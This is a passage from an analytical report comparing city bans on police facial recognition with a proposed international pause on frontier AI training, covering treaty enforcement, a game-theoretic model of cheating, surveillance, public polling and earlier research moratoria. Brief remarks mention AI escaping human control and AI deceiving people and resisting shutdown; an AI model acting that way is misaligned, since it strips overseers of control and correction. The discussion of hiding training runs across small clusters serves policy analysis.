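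The treaty would authorise any member, as a last resort, to hack a project trying to build superintelligence, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force, including in countries that had never joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the project as an excuse to take territory or change a government.

### How long a pause could hold

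Even with all this in place, a pause might become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done.

If the leader stopped alone, the follower would take 12 months to catch up in Gan's main example, not six. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* each month and diffusion closes a share *δ* of a gap that starts at *G*, the catch-up time is:

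(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

A joint pause could last longer because neither country would be catching up, but either might secretly resume training. The other would then have a limited time, called the response window, to discover this and restart its own programme before it lost its position. If the follower secretly resumes, the window is the time it needs to catch up. If the leader does, Gan assumes a window of 12 months.

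The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up through a secret project. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips and double their computing power every six months, so a project that starts later has more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although its visible distance from the leader hasn't changed.

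To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each outcome a value for the country choosing it: 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if the other side finds out in time. If *p* is the probability of that, a country has no reason to cheat when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be at least 32%. As the window gets shorter, inspectors have less time to reach that 32%, so each country has to pay for more intensive monitoring. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more it gains from a joint pause than from a race. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the countries reach that limit when the window is down to 6.9 months, at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

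"Supportable through month 18.9" therefore means that until then, both countries could have good reason to comply and to pay for the monitoring. They might race anyway, since in the model each country's best response to a rival that races is to race too. The date also moves a long way when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Last month in which a pause is supportable |
|---|---|
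| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and needs no diffusion | Never supportable |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

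Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the national values, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In the main example, a follower that cheated and overtook the paused leader would still finish second, because the leader would restart on schedule and reach the most advanced level of AI first.

A 32% chance of detection also means that about two in three secret advances would succeed. The risk of being caught might deter a government that weighs average outcomes, but it would do little to reassure anyone who thinks a single success could kill everyone. Reducing the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in this model, even at the start.

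A pause gets harder to police if the stock of chips keeps growing, and governments have some control over that growth. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Gan takes chip growth as given, so a treaty that used this power might last longer than the model suggests.

### How a pause would end

Finke compared earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how one country can leave. The United States used such a clause to leave its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002.

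The obvious conditions for ending an AI agreement all have problems. A fixed term is easy to verify, but its expiry is no evidence of safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the restricted models might be safe when stronger ones aren't. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an accident on purpose. A panel of safety experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

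Finke recommends putting off the decision. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the pause for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. That would give the others time to respond if an outsider started building one.

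This plan favours whichever government is most eager to resume training, since it can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the term to run out. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the treaty in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. That protects against a premature restart, but a government that benefits from the pause could prolong it by never accepting that the danger had passed.

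### Would enforcement require a surveillance state?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2026. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks would exempt specialised models, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

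People who fought facial recognition have good reason to care whether Hodak is right, but he is mostly wrong about the chip controls. A register of half-million-dollar computer clusters contains very little about ordinary people, whereas a face recognition camera checks everyone who walks past. Inspectors in a data centre would have a similar job to the resident government inspectors that American nuclear power plants have had since 1978.

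The research restrictions are much closer to what Hodak described. Scher's 28 methods include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detector tests and interception of communications. Another would use software to scan people's prompts to AI models, and the models' responses, for forbidden research. AI companies already screen for some dangerous requests, but under a treaty they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that they had screened everything. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could use some of these methods for political repression.

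Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power with little public oversight. They also think narrow legal powers and international supervision would limit abuse. The first argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. As for the second, opponents of facial recognition have heard promises of legal safeguards before, and New Orleans police were still sending photographs to a private face recognition network after the city had restricted searches.

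Hendrycks's version would need less surveillance because it applies only to the largest runs, but it would become less effective as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models in runs too small to be covered. Supporters of a pause may have to choose between one that intrudes on researchers and AI users and one that works for only a few years.

### Hidden and distributed training

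A developer might split an illegal run among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and, if they worked together perfectly, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Slow connections between the sites would waste much of their computing power, but researchers are getting better at reducing this loss. Scher and Thiergart consider distributed training a serious weakness in any plan that exempts small clusters.

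The draft treats chips networked to do a job together as one cluster, wherever they are, and prohibits research into better methods of distributed training. That makes the hundred sites illegal but doesn't help inspectors find them. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informers and luck. They would probably catch a careless company but might well miss a government hiding its own project.

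A secret project would still have to get chips from outside the monitored supply chain and keep its staff quiet, and it could not openly recruit or sell anything. These obstacles would slow it down, which would help if the purpose of the pause is to gain time for safety research.

### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might take a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose denying AI chips to countries outside the treaty, while members could keep buying and using them under inspection. Most countries have no way to make advanced chips, so this rule would give them a strong incentive to join.

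It would not work on the United States or China, and neither has agreed to a pause. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that the US government would propose a system with China for warning of AI incidents, despite Trump's opposition to international rules. Such a system would be a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, but Scher and colleagues also propose transparency and confidence-building before any limits.

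The threat of force is the most dangerous part of the design. Evidence of a secret project could easily be ambiguous, and an attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they think even one superintelligence, whoever built it, would be as bad as a large nuclear war. A government that doubted this would have little reason to sign a treaty that allowed other countries to attack it.

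### Comparison with a city ban

San Francisco's ban probably led to far fewer facial recognition searches by police, even though officers sometimes broke it. A limit on frontier training meant to gain time could also do some good without stopping every violation. But if one illegal model could cause a catastrophe, catching most violators wouldn't be enough.

The table compares procurement control, the main way cities enforce their bans, with a limit on frontier training. Cities have years of experience with their rules, but everything in the last column comes from untested designs and models.

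| | City ban on facial recognition | Limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | One city's departments, plus outsiders who might run searches for them | A few frontier companies, but also every owner of a large cluster, the chip makers, and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers |
| Visibility of violations | A purchase leaves a contract and an invoice; a borrowed search may leave only an email | Huge data centres are hard to hide; small clusters and small experiments are very hard to find |
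| Cost of checking | Low, because the city already employs people to check purchases | High, because governments need a chip register, resident inspectors and intelligence work in many countries |
| Harm from one violation | Possibly a wrongful arrest or months in jail for an innocent person | Possibly nothing worse than a better model; at worst, in the view of pause advocates, human extinction |

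## What surveys show about public support

The Statement on Superintelligence includes "strong public buy-in" as a condition for ending a moratorium, as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, so surveys could one day help decide when to lift it. But the statement doesn't specify which question pollsters should ask or how large a majority is enough.

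### Facial recognition

Pew Research Center surveyed 4,272 American adults in June 2019, a month after San Francisco passed its ban. It found that 56% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36% who trusted technology companies and 18% who trusted advertisers. Most city bans restrict the police, the most trusted of these three groups. Trust in the police was higher among white adults (61%) than among Hispanic adults (56%) or Black adults (43%), and it was lower among young people and Democrats.

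In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 adults whether widespread police use of facial recognition would be good or bad for society, and 46% said good, 27% said bad and 27% were not sure.

Organisations that asked the public about restrictions had often already taken a side. In June 2019 the ACLU of Massachusetts announced that 79% of the state's voters supported a moratorium on government use of "face surveillance". Six months earlier the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, had asked 3,151 American internet users about "facial recognition". Only 26% wanted strict government limits on it, and that fell to 18% if the limits came at the expense of public safety. Massachusetts is more liberal than the country as a whole, but that can't explain most of the 53-point difference.

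In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, commissioned YouGov to survey 4,109 adults in 2019. About 70% supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, and 55% wanted the government to restrict police use to specific circumstances. Many people must have held both views, which together make up the reformist position. In a survey the institute published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 39% of the British public were concerned about police facial recognition. Concern was higher among Asian people (52%) and Black people (57%).

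In August, Jaffer (2026) reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that most Londoners had concerns about live facial recognition, including errors, racial bias and privacy. That doesn't mean most of them want a ban, since someone can worry about errors and still want the police to use the technology to find a kidnapper.

The political scientist Genia Kostka and colleagues compared four countries in a 2019 online survey of 6,633 people. In China, 67% of respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the UK, 48% in the US and 38% in Germany. The Chinese figure may be too high if people there were reluctant to criticise something their government uses.

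At least one city has put a ban to a popular vote. In November 2020 voters in Portland, Maine, approved a ban on facial recognition by the police and other city officials by roughly two to one. San Francisco's 2024 measure was not a vote on whether to keep that city's ban.

### Is AI developing too fast?

Surveys on AI development often ask about its speed. In 2023, 49% of Americans in one academic survey thought AI was developing too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Most of the recent figures are higher. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table shows three other American surveys from 2026, by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), Blue Rose Research (2026) and the AP-NORC Center (reported in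 Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

| Survey | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 6,594 people on online panels | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The February and September figures aren't really comparable, so the apparent lack of change in opinion may be misleading. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds, while 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in Pew's survey and 65% in AP-NORC's chose "too fast". That difference isn't good evidence of a decline, because people without a firm view may choose "about right" if "not sure" isn't offered as an option. In all three surveys, very few Americans wanted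 AI to develop faster.

People who think AI is moving too fast may want anything from mild regulation to a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### Pauses and bans on superintelligence

Most polls about stopping AI development have come from campaign groups and sympathetic pollsters. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey the institute sponsored, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the full report by Bryson Gillette, the firm that carried it out. Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).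 The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers a wider range of policies. The table adds two YouGov polls, one for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Measure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |
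| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 US likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

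These measures differ. In 2023 YouGov asked about the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter, while the Future of Life Institute's pause has an exit condition and no time limit. The Sanders–Casar bill contains a ban, and also a moratorium that would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Data for Progress asked about the two together, so voters who wanted only one could not support it separately. Support for the combination was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

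The Future of Life Institute also reports that 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's report shows that 30% chose "never", a permanent ban, which leaves about 34% who favored a pause "until proven safe". Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Since 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% must have supported both, although one lets development continue and the other stops it. Some may have meant that either would be better than the present situation. Others may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. Among people who work in AI, for example, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

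The British survey for ControlAI found 87% support for requiring proof that AI is safe before its release, well above the 60% who would outlaw AI smarter than humans. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked Americans a similar question about proof of safety before companies release their systems "to the public". A company could obey such a rule and still train any model it liked, so support for the rule is weak evidence of support for a pause on training.

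*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes an academic survey that measured support for slowing AI separately from support for bans. Respondents rated three statements about each on a scale from 1 to 7. The score for bans averages responses about smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient machines, though a person might fear only one of these.

### One ban, two majorities

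The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how much the alternative offered can change people's answers. The institute asked respondents to choose between another policy and a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the temporary ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
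| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Survey results could support both a campaigner's claim that voters prefer a temporary ban by more than three to one and an AI company's claim that they reject it by the same ratio. Support for the ban differs by 42 percentage points between the two results.

Voters can consistently give both answers. Someone who likes safety standards best, a temporary ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. Support for a ban on local data centres followed the same pattern. It was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative was data centres with safeguards.

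The 66% is weaker evidence of support for Amodei's plan, and of opposition to the AI Futures Project's pause, than it appears, because the standards in the question included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control or helping people make biological weapons. The ban's supporters think such guardrails don't exist yet. When the institute asked about that possibility more directly, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed.

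So the survey gives a fairly clear ranking, assuming the standards would work. It doesn't show what voters would want if experts told them the standards would probably fail.

### Crime, China and sponsors

Mentioning the downsides of a restriction tends to reduce support for it, but the size of the effect varies. In the Center for Data Innovation's survey, support for strict limits on facial recognition fell from 26% to 18% when the question mentioned public safety. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the question was more detailed, the share who wanted to speed it up rose to 15%, but the share who wanted to slow it down stayed at 72%.

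Competition with China is the most common political argument against a pause, but it seems to persuade fewer people than politicians expect. In a December 2025 Fox News poll that named China, about 8 in 10 voters still preferred careful AI development to rapid development. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% put speed first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

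However, these answers are about careful development, so they don't show how many people would accept a complete halt while China continued. Voters are also split on the cooperation that a joint pause would need. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

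Recent polls on other police technology suggest that framing might strongly affect public support for facial recognition. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found that most Americans opposed police use of Flock licence plate cameras and put privacy rights above safety. A month earlier, KIRO 7's *Poll Shows Broad Support for Seattle Surveillance Cameras* (2026) had reported strong support for cameras in certain public safety situations, based on a poll commissioned by the city's chamber of commerce. Navigator, a progressive polling project, ran its poll while the press was reporting that officers had misused the cameras. The chamber's poll prompted respondents to think about crimes.

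Police1's *Survey* (2026) describes a poll in which 54% of respondents opposed police use of licence plate readers, but nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. At least some respondents must have held both views. A city council that asks residents whether to buy facial recognition might therefore get a different answer from one that asks whether to remove it.

### Knowledge, age and party

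Many people answer these questions without knowing much about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 53% of American adults felt they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it.

The link between knowledge of AI and caution about it depends on how pollsters measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it was proven safe, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. People who already believed alarming claims about AI would have scored better, so part of the gap comes from the design of the test. Respondents who called themselves advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

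The surveys also conflict on age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern about AI rises from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Ortutay and Sanders report the reverse in the AP-NORC poll, where people under 30 were more worried about the speed of development than people over 60. The two polls asked different questions, and AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, while the AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up for online surveys. Pew has warned that surveys of that kind are especially unreliable for young adults. Young people's views may also have changed, since Gallup (2026) found that they had cooled towards AI more than others had.

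Party differences also depend on the question. The AP-NORC poll shows a 22-point gap on speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast". The AI Policy Institute found a gap of only 5 points on a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Hardly anyone objects to an off switch in principle, but complaining about speed can sound like criticizing the president, who opposes slowing down.

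### How much people care

A large majority may have little political effect if few of its members care enough to base their vote on the issue. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centrist think tank, and the pollster GBAO. Voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. This could be a disadvantage for a frontier pause, whose main purpose is to prevent something that hasn't happened.

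Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at the magazine The Argument, similarly thinks the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters who don't see effects in their own lives. Voters in the magazine's poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters care more. If he is right, today's polls are a poor guide to opinion after a serious accident.

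### What can be compared

None of these pollsters asked the same people about both a facial recognition ban and a frontier pause, so the surveys can't show which is more popular or whether the people who support one also support the other. The 79% support for a moratorium in Massachusetts and the 64% support for a pause on advanced AI come from surveys with different places, years and sponsors, as well as different policies.

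A looser comparison suggests that a frontier pause starts with a more sympathetic national public than facial recognition bans did. In a 2021 Pew survey, more Americans thought police use of facial recognition was good for society than thought it was bad. In 2026, most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and hardly any want it to speed up. Yet only the facial recognition bans have become law. Campaigners for city bans had to persuade just a few councils, mostly in liberal places, and could ignore national opinion.

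To compare support for a ban on police facial recognition with support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both, first on their own and then with regulation as an alternative. Offering the alternative matters because most British respondents in 2019 wanted police facial recognition with limits, and most American voters in 2026 preferred safety standards to a temporary ban.

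## What earlier moratoria suggest about a frontier pause

Predictions about whether a frontier pause would hold have to draw on other things that people have agreed not to do, and the facial recognition bans are the obvious first case. Optimists treat them as proof that a society can refuse an AI technology, much as the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the EU's banned practices as a precedent. Pessimists conclude that refusal doesn't last, pointing to the repeals in Virginia and New Orleans and to police in San Francisco and Austin who had other agencies run searches for them.

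The facial recognition bans don't support the idea that refusing to use a technology is much like refusing to make it, which the optimists have to assume. No city tried to stop anyone from developing the software, and it became far more accurate while the bans were in force. Most cities also restricted only their own employees, which is easier than making a company give up its main business.

The pessimists' conclusion depends on counting a ban as a failure if people sometimes break it, even if it prevents many searches. It also depends on how long a pause needs to last. San Francisco's ban is more than seven years old, while the limits Finke recommends would last five years.

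Scientists and governments have sometimes stopped research itself, which is closer to what a frontier pause would require.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that her instructor insisted to Berg that the experiment must stop. Mertz gave it up. Two years later, new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms.

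In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary and would last until scientists had met to assess the hazards. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI, Grace (2015) found that everyone appears to have complied.

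The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar, on the California coast, with about 140 researchers, according to *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* by Rogers, who covered it as a journalist. They replaced the moratorium with graded rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it relaxed them as the fears faded.

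Grace judged that the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Berg's recollection that 33 years of experiments had harmed nobody, and argues that AI regulation need not stop research either. That is reasonable, but the record can't show that the rules prevented any harm. By contrast, Reason's *Another Pointless Human Gene-Editing Moratorium* argues from the same record that the biologists alarmed the public and brought regulation on themselves for nothing.

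Compliance became harder once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium. A few years later, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the rules adopted after Asilomar.

Local government also restricted recombinant DNA research. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, threatened to ban it. A review board then held public meetings twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city council adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular inspections. Biotechnology companies still came to the city. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude in *We've Been Here Before* that scientists' self-policing is never enough and that public oversight can help a new industry. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, agrees about self-policing, arguing that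 it won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

Grace wrote the study to find out whether Asilomar was a good precedent for AI. The two main differences she saw were that few leading AI researchers were worried and that the danger seemed at least 15 years away. Neither is true in 2026, when the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI have signed *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei worries about the next 12 months. AI is now more like recombinant DNA in those respects, but far more money depends on it than depended on gene cloning in 1974.

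### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Some virologists make viruses more harmful or contagious to study how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Amid the outcry, 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, extended the pause to a year, and then ended it themselves, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research* (Epstein, 2025).

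The US government imposed its own moratorium in October 2014, after accidents at its best laboratories, including one that contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. It stopped funding research that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could exempt "urgently necessary" work. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had later exempted 10.

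The funding suspension was to end once the government adopted a new policy after a broad review. The health department met that condition for its own grants in December 2017 by setting up a special review of risky proposals. Only four projects went through that review in the next seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might qualify. Epstein thinks either the staff misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered funding suspended again until the government had written a new policy.

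A frontier pause would face two of the same problems. Officials had to predict the properties of a virus that nobody had made yet, and some researchers complained that this was impossible. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have been done. A compute threshold partly avoids this problem.

The funding pause also did not cover privately funded research, because no law let the government restrict it. Control of grants helped the NIH enforce the recombinant DNA rules too. Frontier companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government would need a new law to have the same control over them.

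### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain from it. Congress never passed a national ban, but many other countries and some US states did. The UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about whether to also prohibit cloning embryos for research.

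The bans on human reproductive cloning remain in force, and nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned baby. In 2002 a company founded by a religious sect claimed to have produced one but offered no proof. Hardly anyone had much reason to break the bans, since infertile couples can use IVF or donors, and cloning is dangerous. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two live births.

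The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* recalls the economist Jeremy Rifkin's warning, soon after Dolly was cloned, that people might live in an utterly different world by 2025. The bans on human cloning have outlasted that alarm, and they allowed other research to continue, such as work on cloned animals and stem cells.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that using it to create a child would be irresponsible until it was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. The Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions for lifting its proposed ban.

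The second condition soon weakened. In 2017 and 2018, American and British expert bodies concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that these bodies asked for extensive public participation, which is much easier to achieve than consensus.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The organisers of that year's summit called the risks too great for clinical trials but said in the same statement that it was time to define a path towards them, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Prominent scientists responded in *Nature* with a call for a moratorium. Several American scientists had known about the project beforehand and none made it public, which is a discouraging precedent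 for treaty designs that depend on whistleblowers.

*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, did so only through guidelines. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui in December 2019 of practising medicine without a licence. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* reports that China then added rules on genes and embryos to its civil code and amended its criminal law. So in China the breach led to tighter restrictions. But *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* criticises the international moratorium because it still relies on scientists' good faith.

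Commercial pressure to edit human embryos is growing. In June 2026, scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage for research, and others feared this could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). A New York startup, Origin Genomics, wants to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

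### The cases compared

| Case | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Advantage given up | Substitutes | Exit condition | Could one violation defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City facial recognition bans | One city's agencies, plus outsiders who search for them | Easy for purchases, hard for borrowed searches | Help with some investigations | Ordinary detective work | Usually none | No |
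| Recombinant DNA | A small field, but many laboratories could soon do it | Hard, though scientists in the field talked to each other | Months of research; profits were still distant | Safer experiments | A conference to assess the hazards | Yes, if a dangerous organism spread |
| Gain-of-function funding | A few specialised laboratories | Easy for public grants, hard for private work | Some knowledge about pandemics | Safer experiments, for some questions | A new government policy | Yes, if a virus escaped |
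| Reproductive cloning | Laboratories with cloning and IVF skills | Hard before a birth | Very little | IVF and donors | Usually none | No |
| Heritable editing | Many laboratories with gene-editing and IVF skills | Hard before a birth | Little so far, but startups see a market | Embryo screening, for most couples | Safety and public consensus, under the 2015 terms | No, though it could harm a child |
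| Frontier pause | A few companies now, more as algorithms improve | Easy for huge data centres, hard for small clusters | Enormous profits and perhaps a military lead | Existing models and specialised AI | Disputed | Yes, if a model escaped human control |

The small number of frontier developers makes a pause look fairly feasible, although an American court can't stop a Chinese developer. When four nonprofits sued in November to freeze frontier development, they named just five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Far more laboratories could have broken the 1974 moratorium.

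Companies could keep selling existing models during a frontier pause, so the substitutes are better than they may seem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a long global halt, would also allow specialised AI for biology and medicine, and would permit more activities as understanding improved. This resembles the graded rules that scientists adopted at Asilomar. But the halt would end only when people had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. That condition would be much harder to meet than holding a conference, which ended the recombinant DNA moratorium, or adopting a new policy, which ended the gain-of-function moratorium.

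The biggest difference is how much the participants would have to give up. Nobody in the four scientific cases gave up anything like the profits of a frontier company or a possible military lead. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the AI race as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Biologists had a milder version of this problem, because waiting might let a rival make a discovery first but probably wouldn't put a company out of business.

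In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reached a similar conclusion from a much longer list of abandoned technologies. He found that technologies were easier to give up when development was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. Maas thought AI mostly lacked these features. Since then, the public has become warier of AI, but AI companies also have more profitable products.

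### Does a leaky pause do any good?

A city ban that prevents nine in ten face searches probably prevents about nine in ten of the wrongful arrests that face searches would have caused, because each search does harm independently of the others. It does less for people who fear being watched, since they can't know which searches still happen.

Grace uses an example to explain why this reasoning fails for catastrophes. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better precautions halve the rate. The precautions halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but only delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation.

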